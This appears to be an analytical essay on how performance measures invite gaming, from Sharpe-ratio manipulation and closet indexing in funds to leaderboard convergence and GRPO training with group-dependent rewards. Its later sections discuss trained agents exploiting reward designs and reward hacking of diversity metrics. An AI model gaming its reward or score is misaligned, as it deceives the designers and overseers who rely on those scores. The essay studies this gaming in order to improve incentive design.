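| X when B = 1 | X when B = 2 | Mean of D | Mean of X/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
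| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The difference treats the agents as equals, while the ratio favours the one that does well when the benchmark does badly. The mean ratio splits into two parts:

E[X/B] = E[X] E[1/B] + Cov(X, 1/B)

The first part is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 for all three agents. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if X tends to be high when 1/B is high. Its values for the three agents are 0.25, 0 and -0.25. The covariance also explains the earlier example, in which an agent that held only cash had a higher average ratio than one with greater average wealth.

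Some clients would welcome a signal that rewards this covariance. An investor whose other savings are all in the index needs money most when the index is down, and might accept a lower average to have more at those times. A designer without that need can instead divide the total of X by the total of B, which gives 1.33 for each agent in the table.

### Tracking error and closet indexing

Fund analysts call the standard deviation of D the tracking error. It is the denominator of the information ratio, so a fund with a positive average lead can raise its ratio by following its index more closely.

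A fund can't raise its ratio just by moving money from an active portfolio into the index. If it keeps a tenth of its money in the active portfolio, its lead over the index and its tracking error both fall to a tenth of the portfolio's, so the ratio stays the same. To get a high ratio, a near-copy of the index needs a small gain that carries almost no risk, such as the fees from lending out its shares. The fund in the earlier example beat its index by 0.2 percent a month with a tracking error of 1 percent, for an annual ratio of 0.69. A near-copy that beats the index by 0.02 percent a month with a tracking error of 0.01 percent has an annual ratio of 6.9, ten times as high, although its clients gain only a tenth as much. If its tracking error fell to 0.001 percent, the ratio would reach 69 with no further benefit to the clients.

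The ratio is defensible when gains can be scaled up. If an investor could scale up the near-copy's gain tenfold, she would earn as much as with the active fund, at a tenth of the tracking error. But a fund can lend only the shares it owns, so this particular gain does not scale.

Managers with no lead may also want to stay near the index, to keep their jobs. A fund that charges for active management while holding nearly the same portfolio as its index is called a closet indexer. Suppose an unskilled manager trails the index by 1 percent a year on average because of fees, and his employer dismisses him if he trails by more than 5 points in a year. With a tracking error of 6 percent, he loses his job in a quarter of years. With a tracking error of 1 percent, the chance is about 3 in 100,000 each year. But the lower tracking error also means that his clients trail the index in 84 percent of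 years instead of 57 percent. When most managers keep their jobs, the contest has many winners, and Gaba and colleagues' result implies that the manager should hold a portfolio similar to those of other managers.

The economists Martijn Cremers and Antti Petajisto proposed a measure called active share to detect closet indexing, in which a supposedly active fund largely copies its index. Active share is half the sum of the absolute differences between the fund's portfolio weights and the index's. It ranges from 0 for a perfect copy to 100 percent for a fund with no holdings in common with its index. If an index holds four shares at 25 percent each and a fund holds them at 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, the fund's active share is 10 percent. Analysts often suspect closet indexing when active share falls below about 60 percent. Tracking error, which measures how much a fund's returns vary from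 the index's, can be low even when active share is high, because a fund that holds different banks and oil companies from its index may still move closely with it.

Cremers and Petajisto found in 2009 that American funds with the highest active share beat their benchmarks even after expenses, while those with the lowest, excluding index funds, trailed theirs. Frazzini, Friedman and Pomorski disputed this in 2016, arguing that active share mainly reflected differences between benchmarks, since funds compared with small-company indexes tend to have a high active share. They argued that among funds with the same benchmark, it did not reliably predict performance. Their objection concerns whether departing from an index is a sign of skill, and does not make paying active fees for an index portfolio any better value.

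### When the peers are trading partners

Comparison with a peer group can also discourage trades that would make everyone safer. Bielagk, Lionnet and Dos Reis (2018), in *Equilibrium pricing under relative performance concerns*, analyse a mathematical model of traders who are exposed to a risk they cannot trade directly, such as rainfall or temperature. A new contract pays out according to that risk, so traders with opposite exposures can insure each other. Each trader minimises the risk of

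own endowment + own trading gain - λ × average trading gain of the others

where λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about her peers. With λ = 0.5, a trader who gains 1 while the others gain 2 perceives no gain at all.

In the version with two traders, a higher λ for either of them reduces trade in the contract, because one trader's gain is the other's loss. If a trader buys n contracts that each pay Z, her trading gain is nZ and her partner's is -nZ, so she perceives a gain of (1 + λ)nZ. Leaving prices and the stock market aside, suppose she would need 10 contracts to offset her exposure to the weather. With λ = 1, five contracts seem to remove all of her risk, but half of her actual exposure remains. The signal is linear, but the proof of the harmless case doesn't apply to her because she is minimising risk.

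Bielagk and colleagues also find that a trader's measured risk falls as her own λ rises and grows as her partner's λ rises, so both have an incentive to become more envious. As they do, they trade less of the contract and more and more of the ordinary stock, until no equilibrium exists. The traders' risk measures do not reflect this instability.

### Language models that copy the winning document

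People who write web pages compete in a similar way when they revise their documents to climb search rankings. Past rankings are their only clue to what the search engine rewards. In earlier experiments, students playing this role often imitated the documents that had ranked highest. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator in which language models replace the students. In each game, four or five players started from the same document and revised it for 30 rounds to rank first for one search query. All players in a competition were copies of one small model with different personas, such as a student or a professional editor. The researchers prompted the models and did not train them on the rankings.

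Winning documents became more alike from round to round, as they had in a student contest with the same ranking function. The students produced an average of 3.8 distinct documents out of four. Copies of the model Llama 3.1 produced 3.75 or 3.6, depending on how the prompt presented the past rankings. In games with five copies of another model, Gemma 2, only about 2.5 distinct documents remained. Mordo and colleagues conclude that language models imitate winners even more than people do. But the difference between the students and Llama is small, and identical models would tend to write similar texts even without seeing each other's work. A control game that concealed the rivals' documents would separate the effect of imitation from the effect of using identical models.

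An author who copies the top document gains the material that made it rank highly. The ranking function is a fixed formula, so a near-copy receives nearly the winner's score, and a small improvement may be enough to overtake it. Copying also raises the author's correlation with the winner as a by-product. With one winner among four or five, the correlation result seems to favor not copying, but Gaba and colleagues vary a contestant's correlation while holding her mean fixed, and copying changes her mean.

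Imitation in these games was therefore partly useful. When the prompt told Llama not to copy other players, more distinct documents survived, but human judges gave the top-ranked documents lower marks for quality and relevance in most rounds. However, imitation makes the results page as a whole more repetitive, so a reader who wants a second opinion finds the same text again. *RLRF* (2025) trains document-writing agents by reinforcement learning on the ranker's feedback. These agents outperformed prompted ones of the kind Mordo and colleagues used, but a higher rank alone doesn't show whether an agent wins by copying.

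### Rivals on a shared leaderboard

On LM Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. A model's win rate therefore measures its performance relative to other models. In *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) show mathematically that competing on win rate can push developers to build similar models, even though users who can choose a model for each task would be better off with specialised ones.

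In the paper's main model, users choose imperfectly, picking an answer of value v with probability proportional to exp(v/β), where a smaller β means more accurate choices. As an example, suppose β is 1 and an existing AI model's answers are worth 3 on coding and 1 on law. A developer has 6 units of value to divide between the two tasks in a new AI model.

| New model's value on coding and law | Win rate | Weighted win rate | Average value to users |
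|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 73% | 2.19 | 2.73 |
| 3 and 3 | 69% | 2.07 | 2.88 |
| 0 and 6 | 52% | 2.98 | 4.41 |

The model with the highest win rate has the same strengths and weaknesses as its rival but is one unit better on each task. A larger lead in law would add few votes, because users already prefer the better answer most of the time. But users would benefit most from the law specialist, which complements the existing model. Donahue and Raghavan propose a weighted win rate, shown in the third column, which multiplies the probability that users choose a model by the value of its answer. A leaderboard could estimate this value by asking voters for a rating as well as a preference.

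A weaker developer, however, has reason to specialise even under the plain win rate. With only 2 units to allocate, a developer whose new model trails by one unit on both tasks wins 27 percent of the votes, while one that puts both units into law wins 39 percent. As in the normal model, the stronger competitor does best by copying the benchmark and the weaker one by departing from it.

Developers also differ in what they find easy to improve. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model each developer with a production function, which converts investment into abilities. If all developers have the same function, and returns to investment diminish fast enough, there is an equilibrium in which they all build the same model. If the functions differ enough, the models can remain different in equilibrium. In one example, two developers have opposite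 strengths, and each is four times as productive in its strong skill as in its weak one. Each invests only in its strong skill, where it wins two-thirds of the comparisons. A first investment in the weak skill would bring in only half of what it costs.

Developers with different production functions can still develop similar abilities, because the leaderboard's weights can lead them to invest in the same categories. In another example by Raman and colleagues, two developers convert investment into abilities in very different ways, but the leaderboard gives one category 65 percent of the weight. Both concentrate on that category and end up with almost exactly the same proportions of abilities.

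Other kinds of competition reward being different. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) describes producers who compete for customers using AI-made content. These producers gain from offering something novel, so the market selects for diverse models. A model that scores well in isolation may be of little value in such a market. An exact copy of a rival model still wins half the votes on a leaderboard, but it offers nothing new to a customer who already has the original.

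Raman and colleagues looked for both effects in LM Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. Performance converged. From July 2024 onwards, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53 percent, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66 percent. Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind, gaining an extra 4.8 points for every additional 10 points of gap.

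The evidence on whether models kept distinct strengths is less clear. Raman and colleagues compared developers' profiles across eight categories, such as coding and creative writing, and found that their average similarity was almost the same as in randomly shuffled data. They conclude that there is little sign of a uniform profile. But they first subtracted each developer's overall strength and each category's average across developers. The second adjustment removes any profile that all developers share, which almost guarantees an average similarity near zero.

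The remaining differences are more informative. They first grew and then shrank, which suggests that developers have recently become less specialised. Some groups still differ from the rest. Google's and Meta's models, for example, were relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and mathematics. Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused any of these changes, and developers could converge without a leaderboard by learning from each other's published methods.

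## Risk-adjusted ratios and rare large losses

An agent can also change the shape of its outcome distribution, such as by exchanging many small losses for one rare and very large one. A score that divides by a standard deviation penalizes some gambling, since an agent that doubles its spread without raising its mean halves its score. But the score depends only on a mean and a standard deviation, both of which have to be estimated from a limited record. The most studied case is the Sharpe ratio, which measures a fund against cash.

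Suppose that each month a fund gains 1 percent over cash with probability 0.98 and loses 60 percent with probability 0.02, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 percent. Its expected excess return is 0.98 × 1 - 0.02 × 60 = -0.22 percent a month, so on average its clients would do better in cash. Its true monthly Sharpe ratio is -0.03. But the chance of no crash in 24 months is 0.98 to the power of 24, or about 0.62. If there is no crash, the fund's record shows an average monthly gain of about 1 percent over cash and a standard deviation of about 0.5 percent, so its measured Sharpe ratio is near 2 a month, or nearly 7 a year.

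Even when the crash occurs, it lowers the ratio only to a limited extent, because the loss that sharply reduces the mean also increases the denominator. One crash in 24 months gives a ratio of about -0.12. The measured ratio averages about 1.2 across all possible two-year records, far above the true value.

A real hedge fund, Integral Investment Management of Dallas, may have worked in a similar way. It claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998, according to a Wall Street Journal report retold in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002). Its manager reportedly promised 1 to 2 percent a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the stocks behind its options fell by more than 30 percent. Part of the fund's record appears to have come from selling insurance against a market fall. The Art Institute of Chicago, one of its clients, lost nearly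 $43 million.

A Sharpe ratio of 7 is higher than perfect foresight would earn. Goetzmann and colleagues imagine an analyst who always knows which half of the firms in each industry will do better over the coming year, and who bets on that half against the other. Between 1981 and 1999, this strategy would have gained an average of 64 percent a year with no losing years, and its Sharpe ratio would have been 4.26. Its returns varied only between good years and better ones, but that variation still raised the standard deviation and so lowered the ratio.

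### The payoff with the highest Sharpe ratio

A manager can raise the ratio of mean excess return to standard deviation by giving up the best returns. Yearly excess returns of 2, 2, 2 and 10 percent have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3.46, so the ratio is 1.15. If the manager gives up 6 points of the last gain, the returns become 2, 2, 2 and 4 percent, and the ratio rises to 2.89. In practice, the manager would sell those 6 points and use the proceeds to improve returns in the ordinary years.

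Goetzmann and colleagues derive the best way to do this when a manager can buy and sell claims on every possible state of the market. Let p be the true probability of a state, and q the price today of a claim that pays 1 in that state, with interest added. People pay extra for money in bad times, so q is usually above p in bad states and below it in good ones. For an average excess return of m, the payoff that maximises the Sharpe ratio is

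payoff in a state = m + (m / S²)(1 - q/p)

where S is the highest ratio anyone can reach at these prices, and S² is the sum of q²/p over all states, minus 1. The payoff is low wherever claims are expensive relative to their probability. The table applies the formula to a market with three states and an interest rate of zero.

| State | p | q | Index return | Payoff with the highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
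| Bad | 0.25 | 0.3655 | -20% | -22.5% |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.4690 | 5% | 8.7% |
| Good | 0.25 | 0.1655 | 30% | 25.2% |

Both portfolios gain 5 percent on average, but the ratio rises from 0.283 to 0.290. The manager has given up money in the good and bad states to get more in the middle state, which is the usual outcome.

Options produce nearly the same pattern. A call option is the right to buy the index at a fixed price, called the strike, and a put option is the right to sell it at the strike. Someone who sells calls gives up gains above the strike, and someone who sells puts takes on other people's losses below it. Goetzmann and colleagues consider an index with a volatility of 15 percent a year, an instantaneous expected return 10 percentage points above cash, and a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. A manager who holds the index and sells 0.843 calls for each unit of it, at a strike near today's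 price, raises the ratio to 0.731. Selling 0.77 calls at a strike 12 percent above today's price and 2.58 puts at a strike 12 percent below it raises the ratio to 0.743, close to the highest possible value of 0.748.

Clients bear the losses in a crash. At standard (Black-Scholes) option prices, this fund would lose about 38 percent of its money if the index fell 20 percent over the year, and about 75 percent if it fell 30 percent. In the model, the chance of a fall of 20 percent or more is below 1 percent a year. A manager may end up with such a payoff without meaning to mislead anyone. Merger arbitrage, a common hedge-fund strategy that bets on announced takeovers going through, also has returns that resemble those from selling puts and calls.

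The ratio improves more when each return is calculated over a longer interval. For index volatilities from 15 to 25 percent and average gains over cash from 5 to 15 points, Goetzmann and colleagues report improvements of 5 to 42 percent with yearly returns, but only 0.4 to 2.8 percent with monthly ones. With a volatility of 20 percent and a gain of 10 points, the yearly ratio rises by 13 percent, as if the manager had added about 1.4 points of return a year through skill. Measuring more often also reduces how much return a manager would give up to raise the ratio. The manager of a fund with a monthly ratio of 0.6 would give up about 5 percent of its return, but over 60 percent if the same fund were judged directly on yearly returns.

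These are calculations of what a manager could do, not observations, and they ignore trading costs. They use the true ratio, so the gains exclude anything a lucky record would add. The same method works against a benchmark other than cash. A manager who adds the payoff to the benchmark's return gets the highest possible information ratio, which equals S.

### Changing risk midway through the record

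The manager can do more once part of the record is known. Earlier models of tournaments had trailing contestants take more risk to overtake a rival, but a manager judged on the Sharpe ratio has a similar incentive without any rivals. Let h be the fund's average excess return so far, H its Sharpe ratio so far, and S the best ratio it can expect from now on. If h is positive, Goetzmann and colleagues find that the fund should choose its leverage so that its expected excess return for the rest of the period is

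h × (1 + 1/H²) / (1 + 1/S²)

The next table uses their example, in which 40 percent of the period has passed, the standard deviation so far is 15 percent and S is 0.6.

| Average excess return so far | Best target for the rest | Sharpe ratio over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| -2% | As high as possible | 0.43 |
| 2% | 30% | 0.45 |
| 6% | 12% | 0.52 |
| 14% | 8% | 0.73 |

A target of 30 percent requires a standard deviation of about 50 percent, more than three times what the fund had before. If the fund has lost money so far, more leverage always raises the ratio, because large new returns outweigh the old ones. A fund that kept its standard deviation at 15 percent after averaging -2 percent would end with a ratio of about 0.29 instead of 0.43. Since the manager can dilute a bad start and keep a good one, they also gain from taking a volatile position early.

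A manager trying to raise the ratio should cut risk after a good start but keep some. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes a popular version of this trick that goes too far, in which a manager has a lucky start and then moves everything into cash to keep the standard deviation low. In the table's last row, moving to cash would reduce the ratio over the whole period to 0.48, because it lowers the average and because the difference between the two parts of the record counts as variation.

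### Alpha from selling options

Changing the measure from the Sharpe ratio to alpha does not remove the problem. Alpha is a fund's average return minus what a mix of cash and the benchmark would have earned. Analysts estimate it with a straight-line regression of the fund's returns on the benchmark's. If a fund holds the benchmark index and sells options on it, its returns follow a bent line when plotted against the benchmark's. Fitting a straight line to them can produce a positive alpha even though the manager predicted nothing.

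*Performance maximization of actively managed funds* (Guasoni, Huberman and Wang, 2011) derives the strategy that maximises alpha relative to tracking error. With a single benchmark, the strategy is to hold the benchmark and sell out-of-the-money options on it, which pay only if the benchmark moves some way from today's price. A manager can achieve something similar without options by trading the benchmark often according to a fixed rule.

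If option prices follow the Black-Scholes model, though, the trick takes a very long time to produce a statistically significant alpha. For the index with 15 percent volatility, the best monthly ratio of alpha to tracking error is about 0.03, so a manager would need around 3,900 months, or more than 300 years, to reach the usual significance threshold. Guasoni and colleagues note that over shorter records, the chance of a negative alpha is close to one half.

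When options cost more than the index's actual volatility justifies, however, selling them produces a large and statistically significant alpha. This may explain why holding the S&P 500 and selling calls on it has done well in practice. Whether this counts as manipulation is debatable, since the seller is paid for bearing a real risk and some clients would accept the deal if they understood it. The fault lies in presenting that payment as skill and in using a measure that adjusts too little for the risk.

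### A measure that rewards only information

*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), by Goetzmann and colleagues, replaces the ratio with an average of utilities. Power utility describes an investor for whom wealth W is worth W^(1-γ)/(1-γ), so that each extra dollar matters less the more she has. The number γ (gamma) is her relative risk aversion and determines how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls. Rácz gives the measure in full:

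Θ = 1/((1 - γ)Δt) × ln( (1/T) × Σ [(1 + r)/(1 + f)]^(1-γ) )

T is the number of periods in the record, and Δt is the length of each in years. The sum Σ runs over all T periods, where r is the fund's return and f is the riskless return in each. The result Θ (theta) is the steady yearly return above cash, continuously compounded, that would have given the investor the same average utility as the fund did. A score of 5 percent means that the fund was as good for her as a safe asset paying 5 points more than cash. The formula is undefined at γ = 1, but as γ approaches 1, Θ becomes the average logarithm of the excess return. Neagu and colleagues used this as their reward, except that they compared the fund with buy-and-hold instead of cash.

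A manager who gives up a high return always lowers this score, because every term in it improves with r. Changing leverage midway doesn't help either. Each period contributes a separate term, so if future returns don't depend on past ones, the best amount of risk for next month is the same after a good year as after a bad one. Adding leverage or random bets without a sufficient reward also lowers the score, because utility is concave, so a loss reduces utility more than an equal gain increases it.

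To rule out raising the expected score by selling options, one must also assume that investors with the same γ are content to hold the benchmark at current prices. No trade at those prices can then raise their expected utility, so a manager can raise the expected score only by using information that prices don't reflect. With γ = 1.63, which fits the prices in the three-state example, the index scores 2.47 percent and the payoff with the highest Sharpe ratio scores 2.38 percent, so the trade that raised the Sharpe ratio lowers the score.

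To make the benchmark the best choice for an uninformed investor, the designer sets

γ = (ln E[1 + b] - ln(1 + f)) / Var[ln(1 + b)]

where b is the benchmark's return. An index with a volatility of 20 percent and an average gain of 10 points over cash implies a γ of 2.5. Empirical estimates of relative risk aversion usually fall between 0.2 and 10, according to Rácz, but Goetzmann and colleagues calculated their measure with values between 2 and 4. If the true prices of options reflect a higher risk aversion than the chosen γ, selling options will again raise the expected score. A client more cautious than γ implies would then be worse off with the higher-scoring fund.

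The guarantee also covers the expected score, not the score on any one record. With γ = 3, the crash fund gets the following results over 24 months.

| Crashes | Probability | Monthly Sharpe ratio | Θ per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 2.0 | 11.9% |
| 1 | 30% | -0.12 | -109% |
| 2 | 7% | -0.24 | -210% |

Θ is a continuously compounded rate, so it can be below -100 percent. Averaged over all records, including the few with more crashes, it is about -44 percent, whereas the average Sharpe ratio was 1.2. The measure therefore makes the crash fund a very bad bet for a manager who cares about his average score. But an honest fund that beats cash by 0.5 percent a month, with a standard deviation of 2 percent, scores only about 5.3 percent. The crash fund will still look better in most two-year comparisons, because no formula can penalise a loss that is absent from the data.

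The size of the loss also matters. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, calculates how much the measure penalizes lopsided returns. For normally distributed returns, the penalty for risk is γ/2 times the variance. With γ = 3 and a monthly volatility of 6 percent, a skewness of -1, which indicates a longer tail of losses, raises that penalty by only about 3 percent, or around 0.2 percentage points of return a year. Maillard finds that the penalty grows quickly with volatility and γ, and it becomes severe for a loss as extreme as 60 percent. The crash fund's true Θ is about -49 percent a year, compared with -16 percent for a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

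Rácz writes that a manager cannot raise the score by smoothing, a form of false reporting that spreads a loss over several months' reports. But he also presents a linear approximation of the measure, introduced by Stephen Brown and others in 2010, in which the score falls as the variance of returns rises whenever γ is above 1. This implies that smoothing can raise the score. Suppose a fund gains 10 percent in one month and loses 10 percent in the next. With γ = 3, its score is -1.5 percent a month. If the manager instead reports a loss of 0.5 percent in each month, which leaves the client's final wealth the same, the score rises to -0.5 percent.

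The doubt ratio can expose records that are too smooth. Rácz describes this measure, which Brown's group derived from the same approximation. It is approximately 1 plus twice the average excess return divided by its variance, and it estimates how risk-averse someone would have to be to hold the fund without borrowing to buy more of it. A very high ratio is suspicious because an investor who believed the record should want to borrow heavily to buy more, so it is odd that the manager doesn't. In a sample of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had a ratio above 150 at the 5 percent significance level, and other statistical tests flagged about 80 percent of those as suspicious. The crash fund's doubt ratio is around 800 when its record doesn't include a crash.

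### Why fees can still be exploited

A score that rewards only information does not by itself give a manager good incentives, because his incentives also depend on how he is paid. Foster and Young (2008), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, show that a manager without skill can imitate a skilled manager's returns. Suppose a skilled manager reliably beats cash by 10 percent a year. An imitator can use options to make a fair bet each year that gains 10 percent with probability 10/11 and loses everything otherwise. He has a 62 percent chance of surviving five years, and as long as he survives, his record is identical to the skilled manager's.

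If both charge a fifth of their gains, the imitator expects a first-year fee of 1.8 percent of the fund, compared with 2 percent for the skilled manager, even though the imitator's bets add nothing on average. Foster and Young prove more generally that if a fee structure carries no penalty for underperformance, unskilled managers can earn at least as much per dollar of expected return as the most skilled ones. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010) shows that delayed bonuses, contracts that take bonuses back after a loss, and fines all still leave unskilled managers a substantial part of the fees.

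In *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers on returns alone. This is compatible with the existence of a manipulation-proof measure. With γ above 1, a fund that loses everything scores minus infinity, so an imitator who risks such a loss also has an expected score of minus infinity. But no manager can pay an infinite fine. Once his losses are limited, his pay still rises with good scores but stops falling with terrible ones, so the gamble becomes attractive again. Foster and Young argue that investors would also have to see the manager's positions and strategies.

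### Agents trained on risk-adjusted rewards

A trained agent receives a reward after each action, while a Sharpe ratio belongs to a whole record. Moody and Saffell, whose work from 2001 is an early example of reinforcement learning for trading, dealt with this through the differential Sharpe ratio. It rewards each return by how much it changes a running estimate of the ratio. If m is the running average of returns and v the running average of squared returns, the ratio is m/√(v - m²). Differentiating it gives the reward for a new return R:

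[v(R - m) - m(R² - v)/2] / (v - m²)^(3/2)

For a positive m, this reward rises with R only up to v/m and then falls. If the agent has been earning 1 percent a month with a standard deviation of 2 percent, a next return of 5 percent earns the highest reward. A gain of 10 percent gets the same slightly negative reward as a gain of zero. The agent therefore has an incentive to give up the highest returns at every step of training.

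The closest recent evidence comes from a pilot study with a related reward. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained agents to trade three cryptocurrencies hourly. Each agent could hold none, half or all of its money in the coin. The reward was the return after trading costs, divided by recent volatility, minus a penalty for holding the coin in a market crash. One type of agent, labeled "rational", was also penalized for volatility and frequent trading. When trained with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, this agent ended up holding no AAVE or SUI, two of the three coins.

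Holding no AAVE may be close to the best available solution, though Aldridge and colleagues call it a degenerate one caused by a strong volatility penalty. AAVE gained 0.001 percent an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 1.06 percent. An agent that cannot predict the price therefore gains almost nothing on average by holding the coin and incurs several penalties, while holding nothing earns zero. The same type of agent kept trading the third coin, Ethereum Classic, which lost three-quarters of its value over the two-year sample.

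The pilot can't show how common such results are. It reports findings from one training run per configuration, although its methods section mentions five, and it relies on visual inspection of charts. Its reward divides each return by past volatility, which the agent's current choice cannot change, so it is not a Sharpe ratio.

Neither this study nor that of Neagu and colleagues shows a trained agent discovering the hidden-crash strategy. Their agents could not sell options. In principle, an agent can imitate selling a call by holding less of an asset as its price rises and more as it falls, but only crudely when it has just three possible positions. Aldridge and colleagues' agents also could not borrow, so they could never lose more than the coin did.

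Whether an agent with access to options would learn the strategy depends partly on how the designer computes the reward. Suppose the agent trains on many simulated two-year episodes and receives each episode's Sharpe ratio at the end. The crash fund earns an average reward of about 1.2, and the honest fund from the earlier comparison about 0.25. The agent would learn to prefer the crash fund even though crashes occurred in training at their true rate. If the ratio were computed over all episodes together, the crash fund's ratio would approach -0.03, and the agent would learn to avoid it. A monthly reward equal to power utility would have the same effect, provided the simulator includes crashes. With γ = 3, the reward is -0.5 for a month in cash and averages -0.54 for a month in the crash fund. If the simulator instead replays a calm stretch of history, the agent would not learn to avoid the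 crash under any of these rewards.

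## Training language models against the average of their own answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each of a language model's answers with its other answers to the same prompt. The model therefore produces its own benchmark, unlike an agent measured against an index or a rival fund.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as an alternative to PPO that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict rewards, and uses its predictions as the baseline. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. In each update, the model samples K answers, and a checking program or a reward model scores them. The training program subtracts the group's mean from each score to get the answer's advantage. It then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less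 probable, in proportion to its size. If one of four answers to a maths problem is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has -0.25. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and also divided each advantage by the group's standard deviation, a step that some later versions leave out.

A baseline must not depend on the answer it is used to judge, yet the group mean includes that answer's own reward. This turns out to affect only the scale:

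reward - group mean = ((K - 1)/K) × (reward - mean of the other K - 1 rewards)

The model samples its answers independently. If each answer's reward depends only on that answer, the mean reward of the other answers is unrelated to it, so subtracting that mean leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. The factor (K - 1)/K only shortens the step. In maths training, rewards usually do depend only on the answer being graded. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, a verifier gives 1 to an answer equivalent to the reference solution and 0 to any other. The average rises as the model improves, but no answer can affect the rewards of the others in its group.

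### Rewards that depend on the whole group

Reinforcement learning tends to make a language model's answers less varied, so some designers add a reward for variety. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduced DARLING, which multiplies an answer's quality by how much its meaning differs from that of the other answers in its group. *Creative Priming* (2026) compares DARLING with a variant that measures difference by the average distance between numerical representations of the texts. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) bases a story's reward partly on how often its genre, style and tone recur in the group. It uses measures of varied wording only for evaluation, because they are vulnerable to reward hacking.

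With rewards like these, each answer also affects the rewards of the others. If a group contains three copies of one story, replacing one copy with something new raises the diversity scores of the remaining two. The group mean is then no longer a benchmark independent of the answer being scored.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what GRPO optimises in this case. They analyse the version that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Their result holds for any reward that ignores the order of the other answers, and it needs two quantities:

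own(y) = the expected reward of an answer y

ext(y) = the expected total reward of the other K - 1 answers when y is in the group

The second is the externality, the economists' word for an effect on others. Apart from the scale factor, the advantage of y is its own reward minus the others' total divided by K - 1. The expected advantage is therefore own(y) - ext(y)/(K - 1), which determines how strongly training pushes the probability of y up or down on average.

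The designer wants a high average reward for the whole group. When y becomes more probable, the group's total changes through y's own reward and through the rewards of the others, so the correct number is own(y) + ext(y). Both cases have the form

own(y) + α ext(y)

with α (alpha) equal to +1 for the true gradient, the direction that raises the group's average reward fastest, and to -1/(K - 1) for GRPO. If rewards depend only on their own answers, ext(y) is the same for every y and drops out, which gives the harmless case again. Otherwise the sign is wrong. GRPO gives an answer credit for lowering the rewards of the others and penalises it for raising them.

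GAPO penalises answers for being common in their group. The GAPO paper argues that this training is unbiased because the reward doesn't contain the model's parameters. Gao and colleagues point out that this overlooks the baseline, the mean subtracted from each answer's reward, which includes the other answers' rewards. Those rewards depend on the answer being scored.

### Two good answers and two copies

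The error is largest when K = 2. Suppose the reward is

quality × (1 + w × distance to the other answer)

where the diversity weight w is 2 and the distance is 1 for different answers and 0 for copies. Two different answers of quality 0.8 earn 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 each, while two copies of one such answer earn 0.8 each. The designer clearly prefers the first pair. But the two rewards are equal within each pair, so subtracting the mean leaves an advantage of zero for all four answers, and the model learns nothing from the difference between 2.4 and 0.8.

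The bonus does harm when the answers differ in quality. For example, if one answer has a quality of 0.9 and the other 0.8, near-copies with a distance of 0 receive rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, for advantages of +0.05 and -0.05. If the answers are different, they receive 2.7 and 2.4, for advantages of +0.15 and -0.15. Training therefore pushes the model towards its single best answer three times as hard when the pair is diverse, and a larger w makes this worse.

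Larger groups recover part of the bonus. When two answers differ, both earn a bonus for it, so a bonus based on distances between pairs enters own(y) once and ext(y) once. The true gradient counts it with a weight of 2 and GRPO with a weight of 1 + α, so GRPO keeps this fraction of it:

(K - 2) / (2(K - 1))

The fraction is 0 for two answers, 1/3 for four, 3/7 for eight and 0.49 for 64. It never reaches one half, because α only approaches zero as K grows. If α were 0, training would credit each answer for its own bonus and ignore its effect on the rest, as the older method REINFORCE does when it uses no group baseline.

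Whether this is an error depends on what the designer wanted, since a designer might intend α = 0, where each answer is judged with the others held fixed. Gao and colleagues reply that nobody who rewards diversity wants a negative α, and that most of the methods they examine are evaluated by a property of the whole set of answers, which implies α = +1. The reply is convincing for diversity but not for every group-dependent reward. Pref-GRPO, an image-generation method, scores each image by its win rate against the others in its group. These win rates always average one half, so with α = +1 the model would learn nothing. The designer wants better images, and comparing them with each other serves that purpose.

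### Spite without intent

Biologists found the same negative weight in studies of selection in small populations. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, showed that a stable strategy in a finite population is "spiteful", meaning that a player who follows it acts to reduce competitors' payoffs as well as to increase its own. Selection favours whoever does better than the rest, and harming one competitor lowers the average of the rest more when the population is small. The effect is therefore stronger in smaller populations, just as GRPO's α is -1 for two answers and only -1/7 for eight. Heydon (2023), in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*, describes a related mechanism, in which spiteful individuals receive more than their share of others' help. In a population of two helpful and two spiteful individuals, for example, each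 helpful one has one helpful potential partner and two spiteful ones.

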